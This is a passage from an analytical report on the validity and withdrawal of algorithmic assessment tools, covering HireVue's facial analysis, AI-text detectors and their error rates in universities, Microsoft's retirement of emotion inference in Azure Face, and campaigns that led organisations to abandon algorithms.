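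A second audit, HireVue (2020), did address validity. Richard Landers, the industrial psychologist who wrote it, was favourable overall and praised the company's analysis of what each job requires. But he found that the people whose ratings trained the models agreed somewhat less than they should, with coefficients from 0.48 to 0.72. HireVue reported an average correlation of 0.47 between its scores and outcomes such as job performance and staff turnover, across 20 studies and 83,569 people. Landers noted that the company had not described those outcomes in enough depth. He also noted that some of its evidence appeared to come from the same people whose data had shaped the scoring, which tends to make a model look more accurate than it is. The average in Liff and colleagues' later study is about half as high, though it concerns different models.

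### Redundant or invalid?

Parker told Wired that facial analysis "was adding some value for customers, but it wasn't worth the concern", and acknowledged that public outcry influenced the decision. He gave a similar account in VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, saying the decision followed negative news coverage and an internal assessment. HireVue weighed a small benefit against large reputational damage, which comes closest to the commercial ground for withdrawal, that a product is unprofitable. The company never conceded that facial movements had failed to predict performance.

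HireVue's handling of voice supports the same conclusion. If "non-verbal data" included tone of voice, as it usually would, the company's figures counted equally against scoring the voice. Yet it removed only the visual part, and Wired reported in January 2021 that it was still using intonation. The face had attracted far more criticism. HireVue has since dropped the voice as well, and its *Our Science* now states that the software analyses only the transcript. Liff and colleagues give reasons of bias and acceptance for using text alone, citing research showing that non-verbal data can widen differences between groups, that some models work less well on darker skin, and that applicants dislike having their faces assessed.

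A finding of redundancy has narrower consequences than one of invalidity. Redundancy depends on what else the model uses, so facial analysis might still be useful alongside a weaker language system or for a job where smiling is part of the work. Redundancy also doesn't discredit scores from the years when language analysis was weaker, whereas invalidity would, and would raise the question of what an employer owes the applicants it rejected.

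HireVue's critics made the stronger objection. Merve Hickok, a specialist in AI ethics, told SHRM that nobody had independently validated facial analysis as a predictor of ability or success. Barrett told Wired that it was a bad idea to infer psychological qualities from facial data alone. HireVue can't rebut Barrett with its figures, because they concern forecasts of job performance, not psychological qualities.

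Removing facial analysis also left open whether the remaining scores measured the traits they were labeled with. In Liff and colleagues' study, the automated scores had an average correlation of 0.66 with other measures of the same competency and 0.58 with measures of different ones. The gap should be wider if the assessments captured distinct qualities. Some of the overlap may be real, since people who communicate well may also work well in teams, but the same pattern would appear if the scores reflected a general impression of a good answer.

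### OpenAI's text classifier

OpenAI released its classifier on 31 January 2023, when teachers had begun to worry about students submitting essays written by ChatGPT. The classifier was a language model trained on pairs of texts on the same topic, one by a person and one by an AI system. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reported that, on what it called a challenge set of English texts, the classifier caught 26 per cent of the AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the human-written ones.

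The earlier calculation about scowls and anger applies here too. Suppose that AI wrote 20 of 100 essays. The classifier flags about 5 of them and misses the other 15, and it also flags about 7 of the 80 essays that people wrote. About 42 per cent of its flags are right, so a teacher who accused every flagged student would be wrong more often than right. AI wrote 17 per cent of the unflagged essays, compared with 20 per cent of all essays, so the absence of a flag is hardly more informative. A teacher who assumed that every student was honest would be right about 80 essays, two more than the classifier.

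If AI wrote 50 of 100 essays, the classifier correctly flags about 13 of them and misses 37. It also falsely flags 4 or 5 of the other essays, so 74 per cent of its flags are right. That is higher than when AI wrote fewer of the essays, but only because there are fewer honest students to accuse. A teacher doesn't know which situation applies, because they don't know what share of the essays AI wrote, which is what they hoped to find out.

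OpenAI warned that the classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, worse in languages other than English, sometimes confident when wrong, and easy to evade by editing. It told users not to base decisions mainly on the classifier. On 20 July 2023 the company withdrew the classifier "due to its low rate of accuracy", in a note added to the launch page.

OpenAI presented no new evidence in that note. The classifier's error rates had been public for almost six months, but the company had apparently changed its view of whether they were acceptable. It had released the classifier partly to get feedback on whether "imperfect tools like this one are useful", and the withdrawal suggests it decided this one was not, although it did not publish the feedback. Newer language models may also have made detection harder. In the same note, OpenAI said it was researching better ways to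 establish where a text came from.

The developer withdrew this feature because it was inaccurate. A developer can know for certain whether a person or a model wrote an essay by generating the test texts. Emotion researchers have no labels of that quality. A classifier that matched the authorship labels better would remove the objection, and other companies soon built such classifiers.

### Detection after the withdrawal

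OpenAI's competitors kept selling detectors after it withdrew its own. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023) reported that universities had used a detector from Turnitin, best known for finding plagiarism, on 65 million essays in three months, and that 98 per cent of the company's customers had adopted it. The computer scientist Toby Walsh said that if the company that built the chatbots had given up on detecting their text, there was "probably no hope for outsiders".

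Early tests of other detectors suggested that they would wrongly flag honest students, some much more often than others. In the best-known result, quoted in Goldbach's *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (2026), seven detectors wrongly flagged 61 per cent of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. Bowdoin College's *The Case Against AI Detectors* cites a 2023 Stanford study as evidence of the same kind of bias. Many detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, as the simplest one in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) does. People writing in a second language tend to choose common words, which is a likely cause of the bias. If 20 essays in 100 were by AI, a detector with a 61 per cent false-positive rate would be right in only 29 per cent of its flags, even if it caught every AI-written essay.

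Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) collects statements from universities that switched off their AI detectors. Vanderbilt estimated in August 2023 that Turnitin's detector could have wrongly labelled around 750 of the 75,000 papers its students had submitted the previous year. Yale has also disabled the feature. Washington State cancelled its contract in February 2026, after a term in which its detector checked nearly 150,000 assignments. The university estimated that almost 1,500 of them were falsely flagged, assuming a 1 per cent error rate. A third of the AI cases that reached its hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector was the only evidence. Goldbach, who used to build plagiarism software, warns that a university relying on a detector's number can also lose in court.

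Universities drop AI detectors for reasons that don't always include accuracy. Several South African universities cite accuracy, according to Mashabane's *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students' work to train AI* (2026) reports that Southampton declined to renew with Turnitin over the use of students' work to train AI, an accusation the company denies. Arcadia University's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026) attributes a similar decision to new contract terms. Other colleges are instead connecting Turnitin and a newer detector, Pangram, directly to the systems students use to hand in coursework, according to Sharkey's *AI Detectors in College Classrooms* (2026).

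Meanwhile the best detectors became far more accurate. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an older open-source one on 1,992 passages people wrote before 2020, from novels to restaurant reviews, and on matching passages from four language models. The open-source detector often did no better than chance. Pangram almost never mislabelled medium or long passages, whether human or AI, and it was the only detector that could keep its false positive rate at or below 0.5 per cent without missing much more AI text.

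Epoch AI, a research group, ran a harder test with the versions available in June 2026. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 passages by professional writers and scientists, while Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. All three detectors caught nearly every passage that a model had written from a short prompt. When the researchers gave the model five samples of an author's work to imitate, the detectors missed 10 to 18 per cent of the imitations overall, and about a quarter or more of the imitations of scientific writing.

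Finding no errors in 495 human-written passages rules out only error rates above roughly 0.6 per cent. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of human texts would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on 495 independent passages. For Pangram, the table uses 0.6 per cent as a pessimistic error rate and 90 per cent, the share of imitations it caught, as the detection rate.

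| Share of essays by AI | OpenAI's classifier (2023): flags that are right | Pangram (2026): flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 89% |
| 20% | 42% | 97% |
| 50% | 74% | 99% |

Walsh's inference was reasonable in 2023, but it has turned out wrong. OpenAI's withdrawal of its classifier showed that the classifier was poor, not that the task was impossible.

Even a low error rate produces many false accusations at scale. At Washington State's volume, 0.6 per cent would mean up to 900 false flags a term. A student who wrote 40 honest essays over a degree would have a 21 per cent chance of at least one false flag, if the errors were independent. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) observed the same accumulation of risk among university applicants, who each submit several essays.

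Laboratory results may not carry over to coursework. Epoch AI's human passages came from well-known writers, not students. According to AcademicJobs, a journal study published in February 2026 tested 192 texts, including essays by people learning English, and found overall accuracy of 61 per cent for Turnitin and 69 per cent for Originality.ai. Both did badly on texts that combined human and AI writing. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 published articles and found that they disagreed on 118. In 108 of those cases, Pangram classified the article as AI-written and GPTZero classified it as human-written. At least one detector was wrong in each of these cases, unless the article combined human and AI writing.

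### What counts as written by AI

Most of these tests compare texts that a person wrote alone with texts that a model wrote alone, but much writing now involves both. A student may draft an essay and ask a model to improve the English, or supply an argument and let the model write it up. *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?* (Palmer, 2026) reports that a majority of academic staff use AI tools in some capacity, and that universities have not agreed on where acceptable help ends and dishonesty begins.

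In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested AI detectors using 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, half from 2013 to 2015 and half from 2023 to 2025. A language model either polished each abstract or wrote a new one from the body of the paper. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the older originals. Of the older abstracts the model polished, Pangram flagged 64 per cent and GPTZero 38 per cent. Of the recent ones it polished, they flagged 80 and 49 per cent. The model was free to rewrite sentences, so a simple grammar check might trigger fewer flags.

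Whether those flags are errors depends on the university's rules. If the university allows AI polishing, Pangram's 64 per cent is a rate of false accusation. If it forbids all AI assistance, 64 per cent is the detection rate, and the errors are the 36 per cent of texts that Pangram missed. Karr and colleagues report the results both ways, using the same texts and scores.

Suppose that of 100 students, 50 write unaided, 40 write their own essays and have a model polish them, and 10 have a model write everything. If Pangram treats their essays as it treated the older abstracts, it flags none of the first group, about 26 of the second and all 10 of the third. All 36 flags are correct if the class bans all AI use, but only 27 per cent are correct if it permits polishing. That is a smaller share than OpenAI's classifier got right in the first example, although Pangram is a far better detector.

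Raising the threshold for a flag does not solve this. Jabarian and Imas suggest that universities set a strict cap on false positives, partly so that students who use AI for grammar are seldom flagged. But when Karr and colleagues raised Pangram's threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, it still flagged 80 per cent of polished recent abstracts. Another response is to add a third label, "mixed", which both Pangram and GPTZero offer. In the study of admissions essays, however, counting GPTZero's "mixed" and less confident results made false positives about ten times as common. Journals and conferences that allow reviewers only light AI assistance face the same difficulty, as the title of *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* indicates.

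Detection also mostly affects people who don't try to evade it. Karr and colleagues passed the AI-written and AI-polished abstracts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors, and more than 96 per cent then escaped both products. Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram robust against a different humanizer a year earlier, so results depend on which one is used. Pangram also flagged 2 per cent of recent unaltered abstracts in chemistry but 27 per cent in theology. Some of the theologians may have used AI, but higher scores were also associated with long words and academic vocabulary. Earlier detectors probably flagged non-native writers for nearly the opposite reason, their plain wording, so the 61 per cent figure may not apply to current products, although Karr and colleagues did not test multilingual writers.

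"Written by AI" is a clear category when a model produced every sentence from a short prompt, and the best detectors identify such text well. For mixed writing, the label covers at least two separate questions. The first is how much of the wording came from a model, which is a matter of degree that a text can partly reveal. The second, usually the one a university cares about, is whether the student did the thinking. That is a sound thing to measure, but the finished text may not show it, because a student's own argument in a model's prose can look just like a model's argument in the same prose. Better detection of wording would not solve this problem, so it is an objection to validity, unlike the objection that led OpenAI to withdraw its classifier.

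A university can correct the claim without changing the software by treating a flag only as evidence that a model probably shaped the wording. To learn who did the thinking, it has to look beyond the final text. Karr and colleagues recommend examining drafts, revision histories and the student's explanation of the work. Goldbach would grade students on how they develop and defend an essay, which would make the detector's result on the final version much less important.

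## How Microsoft decided to retire emotion inference

In June 2022, Microsoft announced that its face-analysis service would stop inferring emotions. Unlike HireVue and OpenAI, it gave no figures to explain the withdrawal, but it published its reasons, the internal rules behind the decision and the exceptions it was making. Outsiders can therefore follow its reasoning more closely than in the other two cases.

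Azure Face is a Microsoft service that receives a picture from a customer's software and returns data about each face in it. Customers use an application programming interface (API) to build the results into their own products. The service could already estimate age and gender, and Microsoft added emotion to the same request because some customers wanted age and emotion together.

According to a training course, *The Face API*, the software scored each face for anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and a neutral state. The instructor called the scores confidence levels, then told students that a score closer to one meant a stronger emotion. These are different claims, since slight annoyance can be detected with high confidence. If an instructor preparing people for a Microsoft exam could confuse the two, some customers probably did too.

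On 21 June 2022 Microsoft closed the feature to new customers and gave existing ones until 30 June 2023 to stop using it. It did the same with six other attributes: gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. Sarah Bird, a product manager at Azure AI, wrote that the company had worked with researchers inside and outside Microsoft, but she did not name them or give any test results. Microsoft sent customers a notice with the same list and deadline. We therefore know the rules and reasons the company cited, but not the evidence it weighed.

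### The fitness rule

The rules come from Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, which sets out what product teams must do before and after they release an AI system. Microsoft (2022) published the second version alongside the announcement. Its goal A3, "Fit for purpose", requires every AI system the company makes to be a valid solution to the problem it is meant to solve.

Suppose a team wants to sell emotion scores to shops that want to know whether customers enjoy a new display. Rule A3.1 requires the team to explain how the scores would answer that question. The team writes this explanation in an Impact Assessment, which reviewers must approve before development starts. Microsoft's template has a box for the explanation under each intended use.

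Rule A3.2, on construct validity, requires the team to document how well the model's inputs and output represent the concepts they stand for, and what the limits are. In the shop, the input is a few video frames that stand for a customer's reaction, and the output is a happiness score that stands for enjoyment of the display. The team must also document how far the model will generalise from its training and test data, which might consist of actors posing for a camera.

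Under A3.3, the team defines the problem, picks performance metrics and error types, and sets the results it needs before release. A3.4 and A3.5 require the team to plan the tests, run them, record the results and decide how often to repeat them. A3.6 requires it to tell customers what the system is for and give them evidence that the system is fit for each use. For a service like Azure Face, that evidence goes into a Transparency Note, which explains what the technology can and cannot do.

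Without A3.2, the team could comply just by matching human labels, even if those labels didn't reflect what shoppers felt. A3.2 requires the team to document how well the output represents the concept, but it sets no minimum, so an honest team could write "poorly" and still comply. The reviewers might then refuse approval, or the team might be unable to meet A3.6, which requires it to show customers its evidence.

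Once a system is in use, Rule A3.7 takes effect if evidence emerges that refutes the system's fitness for an intended use, or if the use "is not supported by evidence". The second condition puts the burden of proof on Microsoft, as Cronbach and Meehl wanted for paper tests, so nobody has to show that the happiness scores are wrong.

Under A3.7, the team must remove the use from customer-facing materials and tell current customers about the problem, take action to close the gap, "or discontinue the system". It must also revise its documentation and publish the new version. The more natural reading of the "or" is that any one of the three is enough. On that reading, Microsoft could have taken emotion detection out of its sales material, told its customers why, and left the feature running. On a stricter reading, the team must remove the use and tell customers in every case, and then either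 fix the system or discontinue it.

Retiring the feature therefore went further than the rule required, probably because A3.7 deals with intended uses, and the customers of an API choose their own. A recruiter who already scores applicants' faces might continue after that use is removed from a web page. This explanation fits Bird's statement that Microsoft had decided "to not support a general-purpose system" for inferring these attributes.

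Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, described two other products in the post that introduced the Standard. A 2020 study had found that speech-to-text systems across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white ones. Microsoft kept its system, brought in a sociolinguist and set out to collect more varied recordings. More data can help with transcription because people can usually agree on what a speaker said. The other product, Custom Neural Voice, imitates a real person's voice well enough to deceive listeners, so Microsoft restricted who could use it and for what. The company withdrew emotion inference, whose output it could not validate.

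Crampton also wrote that these experiences had informed the Standard, so Microsoft's doubts about emotion inference helped shape the rule it then cited when retiring the feature. The case is therefore weak evidence of how Microsoft would apply the rule to a profitable product that nobody had yet criticised, though the rule's origin doesn't make it a pretext.

### The Sensitive Uses review

Systems that could do serious harm go through a separate process. While completing the Impact Assessment, a team answers questions to determine whether its system counts as a Sensitive Use. If it does, the team reports it to the Office of Responsible AI, the central office that oversees the rules, and follows any extra requirements from the review. Teams must repeat the check at least once a year. They also check a list of Restricted Uses, which have their own requirements.

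Under Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), a system qualifies as a Sensitive Use if its foreseeable use or misuse could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Emotion scores in a job interview would meet the first criterion.

The Office of Responsible AI conducts the review with the engineers building the product, or with the staff who build custom systems for particular customers. The regular participants that Microsoft names are all its own staff. Specialists join when needed. The company's red team, which attacks products to find their weaknesses, helped with Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks. More than 250 clinicians took part in evaluations of Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, and its developers consulted Microsoft's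 disability and accessibility teams. A council of senior executives, led by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, oversees the whole programme and meets quarterly.

Since 2019 the reviewers have handled more than 1,900 submissions, over 450 of them in the year to June 2026. More than 30 per cent of that year's cases involved AI agents or similar automation, and nearly 30 per cent were custom systems. Microsoft does not report how many reviews ended in a refusal, so readers cannot tell from these figures how strict the process is.

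The fitness rule and the Sensitive Uses review can lead to different results for the same product. A party game that guesses players' moods may be invalid without being sensitive, because the guess has no serious consequences. A system for deciding which patients a hospital sees first is sensitive even if it is accurate and fit for purpose. Software that scores the emotions of job applicants is both unfit for purpose and sensitive.

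It is unclear whether Microsoft decided to retire emotion inference through a Sensitive Uses review. Crampton wrote that such a review led to the controls on Custom Neural Voice. On emotion inference, she cited "experts inside and outside the company" and wrote that both processes would now help Microsoft assess such systems. She did not say who made the decision.

### Three reasons and seven attributes

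Microsoft said it retired emotion inference because experts do not agree on a definition of emotion, because the link between expression and feeling does not generalize across uses, regions or groups of people, and because the technology raises privacy concerns.

The lack of an agreed definition of emotion would not be enough on its own to justify retiring the feature. Psychologists also disagree about what intelligence is, but they build useful tests by stating what they mean and checking their measure against it. A developer could define anger as people's own reports of feeling angry and test its software against them. The disagreement is a bigger problem in an API, because a shop, a school and a recruiter all receive the label "anger" and each has to decide what it means.

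Poor generalisation is the strongest reason, because it concerns evidence and applies directly to a product sold around the world. If anything, Microsoft understated it. Saying that a link does not generalise suggests that it holds somewhere, but the studies that Barrett and colleagues reviewed found the predicted facial expression in only about a fifth of emotional episodes. Microsoft's milder wording leaves room to approve emotion inference for particular uses.

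Privacy is a separate objection, which more accurate scores would only strengthen.

Bird gave these reasons for "emotion classification specifically". Her reason for retiring the other attributes was that customers could misuse any of them to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. Crampton nevertheless announced the whole list under a heading about fitness for purpose, and counted smile and makeup among the "identity attributes".

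The validity argument does not apply to most of that list. Age has an exact definition, and a developer can compare the software's estimates with dates of birth to see how large the errors are and whom they affect most. Any scientific objection to guessing age from a face is therefore about inaccuracy or bias. A second person can check a picture for a smile, hair or a beard, and usually for makeup, although some makeup is meant to go unnoticed. Whether the argument applies to gender depends on what the label means. Other people can check a label that describes how a person looks to others, but a picture cannot show a person's identity, so a label that describes identity is open to the same objection as emotion.

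Microsoft may also have retired the visible features because keeping them would have made the withdrawal easy to get around, though it did not give this reason. Customers could have treated the smile score as a happiness score and guessed gender from facial hair and makeup.

Press coverage added another argument against emotion inference. Fortune noted that employers had used such technology to monitor job applicants, and explained academics' criticism by citing research that facial recognition misidentifies women and people with darker skin more often. That research concerns identifying people, which Microsoft continued to offer, rather than inferring their emotions.

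Microsoft's later documents divide the attributes roughly as the validity argument implies. *Face detection with Image Analysis 3.2* (October 2024 version) lists only emotion and gender as retired. It describes age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup as "limited", and invites customers with a responsible use for them to contact Microsoft. The *AI code of conduct* (July 2025 version) forbids customers to infer emotion, gender or a specific age, but its definition of sensitive attributes leaves out age range, hair colour and mouth position.

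| Attribute | How to check a disputed label | Main objection to inferring it from a face | Microsoft's later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Ask the person; the picture can't settle it | Invalidity, then privacy | Retired, and banned in the code of conduct |
| Gender | Ask other viewers about appearance, or the person about identity | Invalidity if it means identity; otherwise misuse | Retired, and banned in the code of conduct |
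| Age | Compare with the date of birth | Inaccuracy and misuse | Limited; the ban covers a specific age but not an age range |
| Smile | Look at the picture again | Misuse, such as treating it as happiness | Limited; the ban does not cover the position of the mouth |
| Hair, facial hair and makeup | Look at the picture again, in most cases | Misuse, such as guessing gender | Limited; the ban does not cover hair colour |

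### What stayed in service

Anyone could still use Azure Face to find faces in a picture, estimate the angle of the head, and check for blur, poor exposure, glasses or anything covering the face. Microsoft kept the label for glasses but retired the one for hair, though hair is just as visible. Glasses can affect how well the software matches a face, and they reveal less than hair does about who someone is.

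Microsoft also kept facial recognition, which matches a face to a known person, but restricted access to it. New customers had to apply and show that their purpose was acceptable. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to win approval, the same date on which others lost the emotion feature. Fortune gave the example of Uber, which used the technology to check that the person driving matched the account on file. Such matches can be tested for accuracy, because two photographs either show the same person or do not. The main dangers are higher error rates for some groups and uses such as covert surveillance, so controlling access is a sensible response.

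Bird also reported that poor pictures had caused some errors that Microsoft had first attributed to unfairness, though she acknowledged that poor pictures may be more common for some groups. Microsoft responded with a tool that warns customers when a picture is too dark or blurred. Better pictures can reduce recognition errors, but a sharper picture of a scowl gives no more information about whether the person is angry.

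Azure Face also still returned landmarks, the positions of points on the face such as the corners of the mouth. A customer with some skill could use them to train a new emotion classifier. Microsoft could not prevent this by deleting its own emotion labels, and has since relied on its terms of use. A September 2024 version of its *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API* forbids customers from using the service to infer emotional states from facial expressions or movements.

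### The exception for blind users

Microsoft also kept the retired attributes for its own accessibility products. Bird wrote that they could be valuable in "a set of controlled accessibility scenarios" and that the company would continue building them into applications such as Seeing AI, which describes their surroundings to people with impaired vision.

This seems inconsistent, because if a picture of a face can't show an employer that someone is sad, it can't show a blind person that either. Giving blind people information that the company considers too unreliable for its paying customers could even look like a lower standard of care.

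The usual reply is Messick's, that validity belongs to a use of a score rather than to the score itself. This is correct, but it can't justify the exception until someone specifies the use. A blind person may want to know what the other person feels, in which case the output is as invalid as it was for the employer. Or they may want to know what a sighted person in the room would notice, such as a smile or a frown. For that purpose, the judgement of human viewers is the right standard, and output that matches it is valid.

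In the earlier example, the scowl detector raised 125 alarms in 1,000 moments. If the software announces "frowning", all 125 announcements are right, because the example assumes that it detects every scowl correctly, but only 35 are right if it announces "angry". The exception is therefore defensible if the application describes the face and leaves the interpretation to the user. An intermediate wording, "looks angry", is accurate if most viewers would agree, but a listener may easily hear it as "is angry".

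Mistakes also do less harm to a blind user than to a job applicant, although that doesn't make them rarer. A blind person in a conversation can hear the other person's voice and words and can ask what is wrong, whereas a rejected applicant may never learn that software scored their face.

The privacy case for the exception is mixed. The person whose face the application describes may not have agreed to it or know about it. But describing a smile tells a blind person only what everyone else present can see, which is much less intrusive than storing emotion scores for an employer.

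Microsoft defended the exception by saying that the technology was valuable to disabled people and that the company would control its use, not by making this argument about validity. Its own rule A3.6 would still require it to give users evidence that the output was fit for that purpose, and neither of the 2022 posts contained any.

### How far the commitment reached

Andrew McStay of the Emotional AI Lab thought the announcement promised less than the headlines suggested. In *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"*, McStay pointed out that Microsoft had ruled out only "open-ended API access" and had retired the feature only in Azure Face. The company had said that it needed to "carefully analyze" other systems that infer emotions, which is much weaker than a promise to stop. McStay wondered whether retiring the Azure Face feature had been an easy win, because the product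 didn't work and was damaging Microsoft's reputation.

He listed other projects that the announcement did not cover. A 2020 Microsoft patent described a system for assessing meetings from people's expressions, bodily states and behaviour, along with the temperature, noise and air quality of the room. Another project, AffectiveSpotlight, picked out expressive members of an online audience and showed them to the speaker. These examples show that Microsoft's interest in emotion went well beyond one cloud service, although a patent doesn't prove that a company will build a product.

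McStay wanted the company to stop processing any data about emotions. The one exception he would consider was software that copies a person's expressions onto an avatar without labelling or recording them. This would also satisfy the validity objection, since the software reproduces a smile without interpreting it. But McStay also had an objection that did not depend on validity. The industry was already moving towards combining facial data with heart rate, location and who a person is with, and he argued that even if this improved accuracy, it could violate a person's right to mental integrity.

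Microsoft's terms of use have since gone further than its 2022 commitment. By July 2024, the *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, which governed customers' use of OpenAI's models through Azure, banned attempts to infer emotional states from physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, including speech patterns as well as faces. The *AI code of conduct* of July 2025 contains nearly the same ban. These terms cover much of the combined sensing that McStay expected. Their examples do not include written words, so it is less clear whether a customer may infer a mood from an email.

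The details of Microsoft's rules have not always been consistent. The July 2024 text's ban on inferring sensitive attributes did not cover age range or the state of the mouth. A passage in the November 2024 version, Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, prohibited inferring "gender, age, or facial expressions". A customer could find support both for and against using software to report that someone was smiling.

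The newer bans also work differently from the retirement. In 2023 Microsoft removed the emotion scores from Azure Face. A model that can discuss any picture has no separate emotion feature to remove, so the codes of conduct forbid customers to use it to infer emotions. The codes cover more products than the retirement did, but they depend on customers to obey them. They also don't restrict what Microsoft does in its own products, which is what McStay asked about.

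### The 2026 rewrite

Microsoft has since replaced the Standard that contained the fitness rule. It announced the new version in its 2026 transparency report, which *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks* (Mitchell, 2026) covered on 2 September. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped write the new Standard.

The 2022 Standard was a list of goals, most of which applied to all AI systems. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) explains that the new Standard distinguishes between models, the platforms that customers build on, and finished applications. Some requirements always apply, while others apply only in particular situations, such as when a system acts as an agent. One chapter covers the technology that Microsoft develops, and another covers other companies' applications that it deploys. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* web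 page, the new Standard also includes policies that used to be separate.

Microsoft has clearly kept the Sensitive Uses review and Restricted Uses. It cannot deploy another company's application for a purpose that falls into a restricted category. Teams still document each system's purpose and limits.

It is unclear whether the new Standard keeps the fitness rule. Microsoft published the text of the 2022 Standard but does not appear to have published the new one, and the 2026 report never uses the phrase "fit for purpose". The report describes tests for insufficient accuracy, reliability and robustness, which might cover some of what goal A3 required. But such tests can miss invalidity, which rule A3.2 was written to catch.

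Microsoft does discuss validity elsewhere in the report. Its researchers have developed a framework, borrowed from social science, for checking whether tests of generative AI measure what they are supposed to. They found significant gaps in the validity of common safety tests, including those in which one AI system judges another's answers. This applies the idea in A3.2 to the tests Microsoft runs on its models, rather than to the judgements a product makes about people.

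The report does not mention inferring emotions from faces either. Its new policy on emotion, the Sensitive Interactions Policy, is about users becoming attached to chatbots. The safeguards for consumer products include responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, so Microsoft's own software now has to infer something about a user's state of mind. The stakes are higher than in a shop, and what people write about themselves may be better evidence than their faces. Under the 2022 Standard, the team responsible would have had to document how well the software's output represented that state of mind, and to act if the evidence turned out not to support the use.

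## Outside pressure, law and the reasons companies give

Microsoft had written a rule under which missing evidence could count against a feature. Organisations that lack such a rule, or don't apply it, usually give up a system under pressure from others. These may be customers, journalists, regulators or the people the system is used on, and they often care more about the harm it does than about whether it measures anything.

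*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns to make an organisation abandon an algorithm, meaning to stop developing, deploying or using it because of actual or potential harm. The algorithms included chatbots, exam grading, child-protection scores and police facial recognition. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 when the paper was written. The researchers built a timeline for each case from news articles, research papers, social-media posts and court documents. They then sorted the events into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and "death", which covers the aftermath. A campaign may skip a phase or return to an earlier one.

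### From discovery to decision

Critics can't oppose an algorithm until they find out that it exists or that it does harm. In February 2017 Pittsburgh began testing predictive policing with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, without telling residents. The public learned of it in October 2018, when the researchers published an evaluation. Students then filed records requests and established that the city had not meaningfully consulted the communities it was policing. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, the students held online teach-ins and gathered 3,600 signatures on a petition. The city said that the pilot had ended, and in September, almost two years after the public learned of the test, the council banned predictive policing.

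In May 2023 the American broadcaster NPR reported that the National Eating Disorders Association had dismissed its helpline staff after they decided to unionise, and intended to direct people to its chatbot, Tessa, instead. Five days later an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa recommended counting calories and losing weight. A vice-president of the association accused her of lying, then retracted the accusation. Two days after the post, the association announced that it would shut Tessa down. But Tessa had by then been in service for 15 months, so most of the delay came before anyone noticed the problem.

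Any evidence about validity should emerge during diagnosis, when critics test an algorithm's output or investigate how its owner designed it. Johnson and colleagues found large audits highly effective. Many organisations cited Gender Shades, which measured the accuracy of commercial facial recognition by race and gender, when they suspended use or sale of the technology. Critics without access to an algorithm sometimes found other ways to study it. In Missouri, legal-aid groups and researchers had nurses fill in assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate how a proposed algorithm would change their home care.

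Audits of this kind reveal error rates, unequal treatment and lost benefits. They are less suited to testing construct validity, because even an auditor with unlimited access to an emotion classifier would not know which people in the pictures were angry.

Dialogue begins when the owner responds, which can take years. Some owners attack the evidence or the critic, as the vice-president did. Others settle the matter privately. One user's complaint that Zoom's virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin went viral. Zoom invited him to a call, which convinced him that the company was serious about the problem, but the public did not learn what it had promised. Johnson and colleagues found that private settlements like this were less likely to lead to a remedy.

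The owner may then repair the algorithm, leave it alone or abandon it, unless a court or legislature decides first. Jordan's government, for example, repaired an algorithm that set how much cash assistance poor families received. After complaints that the amounts were arbitrary, the government used the algorithm to decide who was eligible instead. Most of the owners that abandoned an algorithm did so by choice. Cases that went through the courts or regulators took much longer, often several years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement over an algorithm that had cut their clients' care budgets.

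### What speeds a decision up

Algorithms in consumer products were withdrawn faster than those that organisations used on other people. Chatbot users can share its mistakes, whereas people given a risk score may never hear of it. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to challenge software that reads emotion or personality, because employers often use it on job applicants and employees.

An algorithm is also harder to withdraw when more depends on it. An organisation can switch off a stand-alone chatbot in a day, but when courts ruled against benefits algorithms, officials had to devise a new way to assess people's needs. Johnson and colleagues recommend that owners budget for a fallback before they deploy anything.

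Evidence that a system is invalid can be less persuasive to an owner who adopted it for reasons other than accuracy. Some owners valued automation because it made decisions less personal. One rent-setting product, for example, appealed to landlords partly because leasing agents had "too much empathy" to raise rents. An owner who adopted a needs assessment mainly to cut spending may not mind that it measures need badly, as long as spending falls.

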